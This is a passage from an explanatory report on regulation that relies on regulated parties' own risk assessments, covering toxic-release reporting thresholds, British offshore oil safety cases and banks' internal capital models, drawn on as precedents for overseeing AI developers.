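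Suppose a factory cleans parts with 16,000 pounds of solvent A and releases a quarter of it. It also uses 40,000 pounds of an acid and releases 6,000 pounds. The next year it replaces half of solvent A with solvent B, which is also on the list and evaporates at the same rate.

| | Used, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Used, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported, year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
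| Solvent A | 16,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Solvent B | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Acid | 40,000 | 6,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 56,000 | 10,000 | 56,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The factory reported all 10,000 pounds in the first year, so its recorded releases have fallen by 40%, although its true releases have not changed and it has broken no rule. Anyone who adds up the inventory without accounting for the reporting threshold will count this as a real reduction.

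Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, tried to estimate how much of the recorded decline in Massachusetts could be due to chemicals falling below the reporting threshold. The federal data don't show whether a chemical that disappears from the reports has fallen below the threshold or is gone from the factory altogether. Massachusetts also collects figures on chemical use, and its form includes an optional question about why a factory has stopped reporting a chemical.

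According to the 2004 version of the study, in the EPA volume, there were 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories answered the optional question in 1,271 of these cases. In two-thirds of the answers, the factory said it still used the chemical but in an amount below the reporting threshold. In only about a fifth, the factory said it had stopped using the chemical, with or without a substitute.

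Bennear then predicted the reason in the unanswered cases from the factory's industry, the year, its past releases and its distance from the threshold. Factories closer to the threshold were more likely to have fallen below it. She counted a case as below the threshold whenever the predicted probability was above 50%, which put 72% of the unanswered cases in this group. That rule may overcount, since it treats a 55% chance as a certainty.

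Nobody knows what these factories released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear tried three assumptions. The lowest is zero, which people implicitly assume when they add up the inventory. The highest is that the factory kept releasing the last amount it reported every year. The middle assumption is that the missing releases shrank each year at the rate typical of chemicals that factories still reported. For releases at the factory site, this meant each year's amount was 80% of the previous year's. For solvent A in the example, the lowest, highest and middle assumptions give 0, 4,000 and 3,200 pounds in the second year. The highest happens to match the true total for the two solvents.

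The estimated fall in Massachusetts releases depends a great deal on which assumption is right.

| Releases and period | As reported | Middle assumption | Highest assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the factory site, 1990–1999 | 75.7% | 68.2% | 43.1% |
| Including waste sent elsewhere, 1991–1999 | 53.9% | 36.4% | 30.9% |
| Including waste sent elsewhere, 1990–1999 | 36.7% | 8.7% | 0.6% |

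Bennear's main finding, that the reporting line could explain up to 40% of the recorded decline, comes from the worst-case assumption in the first two rows. Under the middle assumption, the line accounts for about a tenth of the decline in the first row and about a third in the second. When she counted only the factories that said they had gone below the line, the maximum fell to between 15% and 17%.

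The last row is more worrying. Reported off-site waste rose sharply between 1990 and 1991, and if the series starts before that rise, it shows almost no decline under the highest assumption. Still, releases at the factory sites fell substantially under every assumption, so the improvement there was probably real even if the inventory exaggerates it. Some of the factories that fell below the threshold had also cut their use of a toxic chemical, which was the purpose of the law.

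Reporting thresholds distorted comparisons between factories more than they distorted the overall trend. When Bennear sorted factories into four equal groups by their reported releases, up to 45% were in the wrong group. Up to two-thirds of those in the cleanest group belonged in a dirtier one, because a factory can look clean when several of its chemicals fall just under the threshold. In the dirtiest group, up to 24% were misplaced.

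This does not overturn the 2007 study of planning laws. Factories in every state faced a federal reporting threshold, so much of the distortion would affect both sides of the comparison. The estimate would be too high only if planning laws caused more factories to fall below the threshold than would have done so anyway. That possibility is a reason to check how many chemicals each factory reports, as Bennear did. Her abstract lists larger falls in releases and more source reduction among the effects of the laws, but not a fall in the number of chemicals reported, which is mildly reassuring.

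A high reporting threshold can leave many facilities' releases unreported. When the federal government lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose by 69 million pounds to 443 million. About half of the increase came from facilities that had not reported lead the year before. The government estimated that the paperwork for that change would cost $80 million in the first year, so removing every threshold would be expensive. As a cheaper improvement, Bennear suggests that the federal form ask factories, as Massachusetts does, why they have stopped reporting a chemical.

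## Safety cases for offshore oil platforms

Disasters on offshore oil platforms are rare and severe, as AI catastrophes would be, so the offshore industry is a closer precedent for AI than food processing or factory pollution. A single platform disaster can kill most of a crew. Food poisoning and chemical pollution happen often enough for researchers to compare the totals before and after a rule takes effect, but platform disasters are too rare for that.

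Britain regulates the risk of major accidents on offshore oil platforms through the safety case, a document in which a platform's operator argues that it has found the ways such an accident could happen there and has them under control. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the argument.

### Piper Alpha

In July 1988, hydrocarbons leaked on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) describes how they vaporised, mixed with air and ignited. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the leak probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. The platform lacked a reliable way for one shift to tell the next what it had taken apart. A rule requiring a safety valve would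 not have helped, because the pump normally had one.

Cullen's 1990 report recommended replacing Britain's detailed rules with a "goal-setting" regime modelled on Norway's. Norway had changed its approach after the Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. The British Parliament put the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, in charge of the new system. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) recounts this history.

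Safety cases predate the offshore system. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces them to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Britain also had rules on major accidents at onshore plants from 1984, but Barrell (1992) notes that it did not apply them offshore. The new offshore system kept some specific requirements alongside safety cases. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Cullen thought both kinds of rule were necessary.

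### Building a safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a gas platform with 100 people on board. It describes the platform, its surroundings and the work, then looks for every way a major accident could start. Gas could leak from a compressor, a ship could hit the platform, or a well could blow out. The company must consult the workers' safety representatives, who may know about problems that onshore engineers have missed, but it does not have to accept their proposals.

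The company then estimates how likely each accident is and how many people it would kill. For an explosion, a simple version of the calculation is:

expected deaths per year = large leaks per year × chance that a leak ignites × deaths per explosion

If the platform has a large leak once in 50 years, one leak in 100 ignites, and an explosion would kill 20 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.004 a year. Over the platform's remaining 20 years, that comes to 0.08 deaths.

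These estimates help the company choose its controls. British law requires it to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". This means the company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a £1 million blast wall would halve the deaths from an explosion, preventing an expected 0.04 deaths over the platform's life. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall's benefit is £80,000. That is less than a tenth of its cost, so the company could reasonably argue against building it.

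But if large leaks are really ten times as common, the benefit is £800,000 and the company would probably have to build it. There may be too few explosions on similar platforms to show which estimate is right. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, reviewed the methods companies used for such estimates, concentrating on the parts assessors found hardest to judge. HSE had by then assessed around 250 safety cases in two years.

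HSE's guidance sets some standards in advance. For example, it normally calls for enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board, so this platform would need 150 places unless the company could justify a different standard.

The company also has to show how its evidence supports its conclusions. If it claims that everyone could reach a lifeboat before smoke filled the living quarters, it might support the claim with fire calculations, an escape route plan and times from evacuation drills. Officials and industry representatives told the Transportation Research Board that most safety cases run to several hundred pages, largely because of technical appendices.

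HSE specialists in subjects such as diving and electrical control assess the safety case using the guides in *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*. They may challenge a company's decision by asking for more detail or a better justification, and they often help the company strengthen its case. HSE then decides whether to accept the case. Acceptance means that the company has made a reasoned case. *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance on an earlier version of the regulations, warns that acceptance is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe".

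This procedure puts the burden of proof on the company. An offshore operator must convince HSE that its safety case is adequate before operating, whereas a Massachusetts factory can keep its chemical plan on site, where officials may later find fault with it. The operator is then legally required to follow its safety case and to review the whole document at least every five years.

### Deepwater Horizon and the American rule

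In April 2010, the United States still regulated offshore drilling mainly through detailed equipment rules, which covered matters as specific as the cement around a well and the colour of warning signs. That month, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 5 million barrels of oil.

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, also had a voluntary standard for safety management programmes, which regulators had encouraged companies to follow since the mid-1990s. In 2006 the regulators proposed to make such programmes compulsory. Their investigations of past incidents suggested that the equipment rules were not producing systematic hazard analysis, rigorous maintenance or good communication between operators and contractors. They had not finished the rule when the well blew out.

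The accident record had given little reason to hurry. According to the Transportation Research Board, many observers thought the existing rules were working well, and weeks earlier President Obama had said that new technology made offshore drilling significantly safer.

The government completed the Safety and Environmental Management Systems rule in October 2010. Operators must analyse hazards, write operating procedures, control changes to equipment and methods, train workers and investigate incidents. At first they could audit themselves. Officials found that many operators adopted ready-made programmes and cared more about documenting them than using them, so the regulator began to require outside auditors. The regulator could not accredit the auditors itself, so it delegated this to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body.

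The American and British rules require similar planning, but the regulators check it very differently. The figures below are from 2015 and 2016.

| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main document | Safety case for each installation | Operator's safety management programme |
| Before operation | HSE must accept the safety case | The regulator reviews permits but does not have to approve the programme |
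| Inspections | Specialists usually give notice and may stay two or three days | Inspectors follow a checklist, usually for a few hours, sometimes without notice |
| Installations | About 320 | More than 2,000 |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in the offshore division | About 120 inspectors and 130 engineers |
| Formal notices in a year | 35 | Nearly 2,400 |

The difference in notices does not show that British platforms were safer. HSE found more than 750 breaches in 2015 but settled most of them without a formal notice. The effect of the American rule is also hard to judge, because most drilling contractors work internationally and already had to run management programmes in other countries.

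### What the accident data can show

HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counts oil and gas leaks because disasters like Piper Alpha begin with a leak. The leak rate is the number of leaks in a year divided by average daily production, in millions of barrels of oil or the equivalent in gas.

| | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major leaks | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
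| Significant leaks | 39 | 33 | 20 | 15 |
| Minor leaks | 58 | 50 | 39 | 53 |
| Leaks outside the production process | 0 | 7 | 35 | 22 |
| Leak rate | 67 | 60 | 59 | 67 |
| Reported injuries per 100,000 workers | 469 | 346 | 365 | 317 |

Major and significant leaks fell from 47 to 16, a drop of about 60% after adjusting for lower production, but the overall leak rate was the same in 2021 as in 2012. Some of the apparent fall in serious leaks may come from a change in how HSE classified leaks outside the production process, such as spilled diesel. The zero recorded for these leaks in 2012 probably reflects the old classification rather than an absence of spills.

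Serious leaks have not kept falling steadily since. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's main association, lists 27 significant leaks in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with no major ones in either year. These are unvalidated HSE figures, and the categories involve some judgement. In HSE's *OMAHAC 7 May 2025* (2025), notes of a meeting with industry and unions, officials said that some gas releases in 2024 had received a lower rating because of their location or low potential to escalate.

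The injury rate fell by about a third between 2012 and 2021, but that does not show that disasters became less likely, because a company can prevent falls on stairs while neglecting its gas pipes. Wilkinson points out that injury rates do not correlate with the control of fires and explosions.

HSE's inspection scores relate more directly to major hazards and are less reassuring. In 2021 inspectors rated 26% of the topics they examined as poor or worse, and maintenance was the most common problem. The training company Astutis reports 30% for 2024, a year with no deaths. HSE visits weaker operators more often, so these percentages probably overstate how bad the average platform is. OEUK's *Health & Safety* describes a shrinking maintenance backlog, but a union representative at the 2025 meeting said that backlogs were not being cleared and that workers feared raising concerns.

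These figures begin about 20 years after the rules did, so they cannot show what safety cases achieved. Norway has tried to measure disaster risk more directly. Its regulator counts warning events, such as gas leaks and losses of well control, weights each type by its danger, and combines the weighted counts into an index. The index suggested that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. The Transportation Research Board could not verify this because there had been too few major accidents to check it against. Even if the estimate is right, nobody knows how much of the fall came from regulation.

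A good safety record is weak evidence that the rules work. If the chance of a disaster each year is p, the chance of having none in n years is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a country can expect one disaster every 30 years on average, and new rules cut the risk to one every 60 years. The chance of going 30 years without a disaster would be 36% under the old rules and 60% under the new ones. A 30-year period without a disaster is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the rules halved the risk as if they did nothing. Similarly, one disaster does not prove that the rules have failed.

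The Transportation Research Board found only one study of any industry, Bennear's work on toxic chemicals, that could support a causal link between management-based rules and better outcomes. The Board adds that plants under the planning laws in that study no longer showed a statistically significant improvement after six years, which is some evidence that the effect fades.

A government could instead set a limit on leaks or other warning events. The Board doubts that these events track disaster risk closely enough for an enforceable limit, and companies that report their own incidents might hide some if each one counted against them. The Board recommends using data on these events to guide inspections and improve the rules. The American regulator has set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which gives companies less reason to conceal them.

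### The Nimrod safety case

Critics worry that a safety case can become an exercise in writing a convincing document. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss for the British government. BAE Systems, which manufactured the aircraft, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had served as an independent adviser.

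The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers", according to the Haddon-Cave review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people preparing it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concludes, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He therefore blamed how this safety case was prepared and did not recommend abandoning the method. He did recommend renaming safety cases "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming safety at the outset, and returned to the proposal in his 2017 lecture *Zen and Safety Cases*.

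Leveson (2011) writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls this confirmation bias and lists it among her main criticisms. In response, it asks engineers to investigate why a system might be unsafe as well as why it might be safe.

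Wilkinson, who spent ten years at HSE regulating the offshore industry and helping to develop its safety case system, accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger, but says this is why Britain and Australia rely on a strong regulator to challenge each case. The Nimrod example partly supports his argument, because the military had no independent airworthiness authority at the time. Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) records that the government agreed to create one after the review. But the Nimrod safety case did have an independent adviser, whose involvement did not prevent its failings.

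Leveson also doubts that regulators will be adversarial. In Rae and Ladkin's *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Rae reports her suggestion that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it. Ladkin asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is reasonable, but it does not show that offshore inspectors avoid this bias.

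Wilkinson's other objections are more persuasive. Leveson wrote that the offshore industry had "much higher accident rates" under safety cases, but Wilkinson could find no source for this in her paper and says published North Sea data do not support it. Leveson also compares safety cases with the stricter approach of the American nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ widely in design. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory that prescriptive rules work best when operations are alike.

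Evidence that safety cases improve safety is still thin. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. But the review covered perceived benefits, not accidents. Habli and his co-authors, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the method's value poor. They reject the criticism that companies only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They argue that researchers should ask whether spending the same money and effort on something else would make people safer.

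### The staff a safety case regime needs

Wilkinson's defence depends on regulators who can tell a good argument from a merely well-written one. HSE's offshore division includes specialists in well engineering, electrical control, diving, emergency planning and human error. In 2016, it had roughly one employee for every two or three installations. Norway's regulator had 170 staff and oversaw about 140 rigs and platforms. When Norway moved away from detailed rules, it had to retrain its existing staff and hire many technical experts.

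Judging a safety case takes more expertise than confirming from a checklist that a valve is in place, because the inspector has to notice if the company has left out a way for the valve to fail or assumed an unrealistically low leak rate. American officials told the Transportation Research Board that many of their inspectors had never needed this kind of knowledge. Their agency also struggled to recruit and keep qualified engineers because oil companies paid much more. Britain covers part of the cost by charging operators for the hours HSE spends reviewing their safety cases and inspecting their installations.

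British and Norwegian officials also work closely with the companies. Norway stations teams at operators' onshore offices to help check that the operators are carrying out their plans. Officials, companies and unions told the Board that this cooperation made the system work, but a speaker from a coastal community objected that operators had too much say over which risks were acceptable. British safety cases are not public, so outsiders can do little to check whether HSE challenged a company's assumptions or came to share them.

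## Banks' internal risk models and fixed capital floors

Large banks in many countries use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a fixed formula converts those estimates into a minimum amount of capital. Loan defaults, unlike platform disasters, happen every year, so researchers can compare a bank's estimates with the defaults that followed. They have found that banks tended to understate risk most when doing so saved them the most capital. Regulators responded by setting a fixed floor under the capital requirements that the models produce.

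### What capital is for

A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money, including customers' deposits, and the rest with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 92 comes from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If they fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose all 8, and the depositors or the government must cover the other 2. The bank lends out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash.

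Shareholders have a reason to want less capital. A profit of 1 on the loans is a return of 12.5% on capital of 8, but about 42% on capital of 2.4. Lenders would normally charge a bank more for borrowing so heavily, but depositors with government insurance have little reason to. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, explain that deposit insurance and expected bailouts encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. Capital rules make shareholders bear more of the losses.

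### From Basel I to Basel III

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees international standards that countries then write into their own law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into groups with fixed risk weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. The calculation for each asset was simple:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount

A company loan of 100 had a weight of 100%, so it needed capital of 8, whether the borrower was a sound manufacturer or a struggling one. Because the struggling one paid more interest, a bank could raise its returns without extra capital by lending to the riskier companies within a group.

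Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach and a model-based one. Under the standard approach, most company loans kept the 100% weight. Under the model-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates figures such as how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. If the model gives the loan of 100 a weight of 30%, the bank needs only 2.4 of capital.

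Officials rely on the bank's knowledge of its borrowers and check how the bank produces its estimates, as in Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation. Before a German bank could use a model to calculate its capital requirements, it had to show the supervisor that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults every year. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

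But an offshore operator's risk estimate is one part of an argument that specialists read and challenge. A bank's estimate goes straight into a formula, so every reduction in estimated risk lowers the capital the bank must hold by a definite amount. The bank makes the estimate and benefits from a low one, much like an AI developer testing its own model before release.

Basel III, which regulators negotiated after the 2008 financial crisis, kept the models but added two fixed limits. The leverage ratio requires capital (on a narrower definition) of at least 3% of everything the bank has lent or invested, without any risk weights. For the loan of 100, that is 3, whatever the model's estimate. The output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017, requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard approach. For the loan of 100, this raises the requirement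 back to 72.5% of 8, or 5.8.

That figure assumes the bank has only one loan. The real floor applies to the bank's total, so its effect on any one loan depends on the other loans. In the table below, each loan is for 100 and has a standard weight of 100%.

| The bank's loans, with model weights | Capital from the models | Floor | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One loan at 30% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
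| Two loans, at 30% and 100% | 10.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two loans, at 30% and 120% | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.0 |

In the last row the floor has no effect, and the first loan still adds only 2.4 to the bank's requirement. If the loan's weight should be 60%, the floor will not correct the error. In the second row the floor does apply, but it depends only on the standard weights, so the bank could replace its second borrower with a somewhat riskier one and need no more capital, which is the same problem as under Basel I on a smaller scale.

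### Two estimates of the same borrower

Behn and colleagues tested the German banks' models using 2008–2012 data from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, only 45 adopted the model-based approach, because it was expensive to set up. These were mostly the biggest banks, and they made about half the loans.

The banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, because the supervisor had to approve each set of models and could not examine them all at once. For several years, then, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement didn't, though it reported a probability of default for both.

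For loans under the model-based approach, the banks' default estimates affected their capital requirements and were much too low. On average, the banks estimated that 1.8% of these loans would default within a year, but 2.6% did. For loans still awaiting approval for that approach, the estimates had no effect on capital and were slightly too high. The banks estimated that 2.6% would default, and 2.2% did.

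The two sets of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where one bank had moved the loan to the new approach and the other had not. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting in the next year, and the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's. For a typical borrower, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement from 5.2 to about 6 per 100 lent.

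This is stronger evidence than any in the offshore or food safety cases, because it compares two assessments of the same company in the same year under different rules. The result also holds after controlling for differences between banks.

Banks' estimates understated default risk most where a lower estimate saved the most capital. For safe borrowers, the capital requirement rises steeply with estimated risk, so a small cut in a low estimate saves much more capital than the same cut in a high one. Behn and colleagues sorted the model-based loans into four equal groups by the bank's estimate and recalculated the capital requirement using actual defaults.

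| Bank's estimated probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100, from estimates | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The banks would have needed an estimated €34.7 billion of additional capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. About €24 billion of that came from the supposedly safest group. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year than banks with plenty.

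### Whether the banks knew

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and their results allow more innocent explanations. The underestimation was mostly in new lending. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when a bank moved them to the new approach. Actual defaults exceeded the estimates by more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

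One possible reason for the low estimates is a "winner's curse". When several banks assess a company, the bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms, so its estimate is the one that ends up in the register. The registered estimates would then be too low on average even if every bank was honest. But a bank that thought a company was safe would charge it less interest, and these banks charged more. The average rate was 8.8% on loans under the model-based approach and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained for loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that loan officers knew about risks that the reported estimates left out. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the rest, because Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayment data and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

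In the advanced version of the approach, where banks estimated more of the inputs, risk weights were lower and losses were higher. This suggests that the main cause was not an overly rigid approval process that left banks stuck with models they knew to be wrong, since banks should then have done better with more freedom.

The supervisor approved all of these models. It had hundreds to examine, one at a time, and a single portfolio has too few defaults in a year for a supervisor to tell a biased model from bad luck. The researchers could pool nearly 238,000 observations of model-based loans and compare the estimates with interest rates, which the supervisor did not see. The European Central Bank, which now supervises many of these banks, started a review of internal models in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that better supervision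 is enough. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and think it would apply even to models the supervisor built.

### Trading losses

Banks also use their own models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. The usual measure was value at risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Under the Basel rules of the time, the bank multiplied this figure by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR, then by at least three to get its capital requirement. With a multiplier of three, the requirement would be about $474 million, and a model that halved the VaR would reduce it by about $237 million.

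Regulators count exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the VaR, to catch models that underestimate risk. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone. A fifth exception puts it in the yellow zone, where it faces more scrutiny and the multiplier can rise above three. The multiplier reaches four at ten exceptions.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, covering 497 bank-quarters. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, so cautious and reckless banks should both average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

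Exceptions were more frequent at weakly capitalised banks. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected every bank in the same quarter. They also found that weakly capitalised banks' reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, which is one way a bank could keep the figure down. Sizova reports evidence of under-reporting in a larger dataset of the same kind.

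An alternative explanation is that the 2008 crisis drained some banks' capital and made their models inaccurate at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank just below the line has a lot to lose from another exception, while one just above it already faces much of the penalty and so has less reason to be careful. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below it.

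A model's quality probably does not change that much between the fourth exception and the fifth. The exact multiple is uncertain, though, because the sample has only 16 banks and few of their quarters fall near that threshold.

From 2002 to 2006 the banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far fewer than their models implied, so if anything they overstated their risks. From 2007 to 2009 they averaged 1.52. Much higher market volatility accounts for part of the rise, but the link between low capital and exceptions was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. The penalty for understating risk comes later, when the bank may find it easier to raise capital, and it may never come if prices stay calm.

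### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits made the trades from its London office. Other traders had nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who worked in that unit, the "London Whale" for the size of his positions.

In January 2012 the unit's VaR rose above its internal limit. At the end of the month, the bank switched to a new VaR model that cut the unit's reported risk by about half. The trades were as risky as before, but the unit was back under its limit, and the traders then made their positions much larger. In May the bank disclosed heavy losses and returned to the old model.

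JPMorgan's own review, published in 2013, found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. Staff had believed that the old model overstated the risk, so they may not have meant to hide anything. But people check less carefully for mistakes in a result they want, and the traders needed a lower risk figure at the time.

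The old model would not have predicted the loss either. It put the unit's one-day VaR at roughly $130 million, and VaR does not measure how bad the worst days will be or how losses will build up over several months. But by changing the model, the bank lost a warning. A limit on VaR can restrain traders only if neither they nor the managers who share their interests can easily change how the bank calculates it.

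### Arguments for models and for simple rules

The main argument for keeping the models is that banks also exploited Basel I's fixed weights, without needing to misreport anything. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low fixed weights on mortgage-backed securities encouraged banks to buy so many that the securities endangered the whole financial system.

Fixed weights also discard information about which borrowers are riskier. The German models underestimated the level of risk, but those in use under the new approach predicted which borrowers would default better than the models still awaiting approval did. Under a rule that ignores the models, a bank must hold the same capital against its best and worst company loans. Higher capital requirements can also reduce lending. Behn and colleagues cite a British study in which a one-percentage-point increase in capital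 requirements reduced a bank's loan growth by 6.5 to 7.2 points. They draw no conclusion about whether the German reform did more harm than good overall, since it may have directed credit to better borrowers.

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in a 2012 speech. Haldane argued that financial crises are rare and each is different, so a model with thousands of parameters will fit the past closely and predict the next crisis badly. Complicated rules also give banks more ways to hide risk from outsiders. Looking at about 100 large banks, Haldane found that a simple leverage ratio before the 2008 crisis predicted bank failures better than the risk-weighted ratio did.

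That result comes from a time when most countries did not regulate the leverage ratio, so banks had little reason to manipulate it. It would probably predict less well as a binding rule. A leverage ratio also treats a government bond and a loan to a start-up as equally risky, which gives a bank close to the limit a reason to sell the bond. The United States has since loosened its version for the largest banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says banks are using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Critics of a strict leverage ratio would predict this, though Bowman is describing her own agency's reform.

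The output floor is a compromise in which banks keep their models, but the standard approach limits how far the models can reduce their required capital. Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further.

The German figures give a rough idea of how much a floor would correct, assuming that every loan has a standard weight of 100%. For a bank that lends only to the supposedly safest group, the floor raises capital from 1.9 per 100 to 5.8, close to the 6.1 that actual defaults imply. For a bank that lends equally to all four groups, the estimates give an average of 6.5. The floor doesn't raise this bank's capital, because 6.5 is already above it, but the bank is still well short of the 9.4 that actual defaults imply. German banks had more unsecured lending in the safest group than in any other, so the floor would have applied to them more often than this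 second example suggests.

Basel III also sets a minimum for each loan's estimated probability of default, which is 0.05% for company loans. In the safest German group, the average estimate was already 0.06%, although the actual default rate was 0.53%, so a minimum of 0.05% would have made little difference.

### Where the floor stands in 2026

Britain's final rules, set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), bring the floor into force on 1 January 2027. Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* describes a phase-in lasting until 2030. The regulator's reasons include a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights, and fairer competition between banks that use models and those that don't. The second reason fits the German evidence that banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. The regulator is also withdrawing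 permission for banks to use their own models of default for some commercial property loans.

The rules are a year later than planned because the regulator was unsure when other countries would act and worried about competitiveness. The floor doesn't stop a government from reducing capital requirements across the board, since it only sets a minimum for the modelled total relative to the standard one. In November, Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reported that the Bank of England had proposed lower requirements for Britain's largest domestic lenders.

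The European Union's floor started at 50% in 2025 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some kinds of lending until the end of 2032. The EU is now considering changes. According to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026), making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033.

The United States does not have the Basel floor. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both internal models and standard weights, and must meet the stricter result. Regulators proposed adding a 72.5% floor in 2023 but later abandoned the proposal (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). In March 2026 they proposed a simpler rule, under which banks with at least $700 billion in assets would make a single calculation with standard methods and would no longer use the current approaches that rely on internal models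 (Orrick, 2026). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Federal Reserve to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

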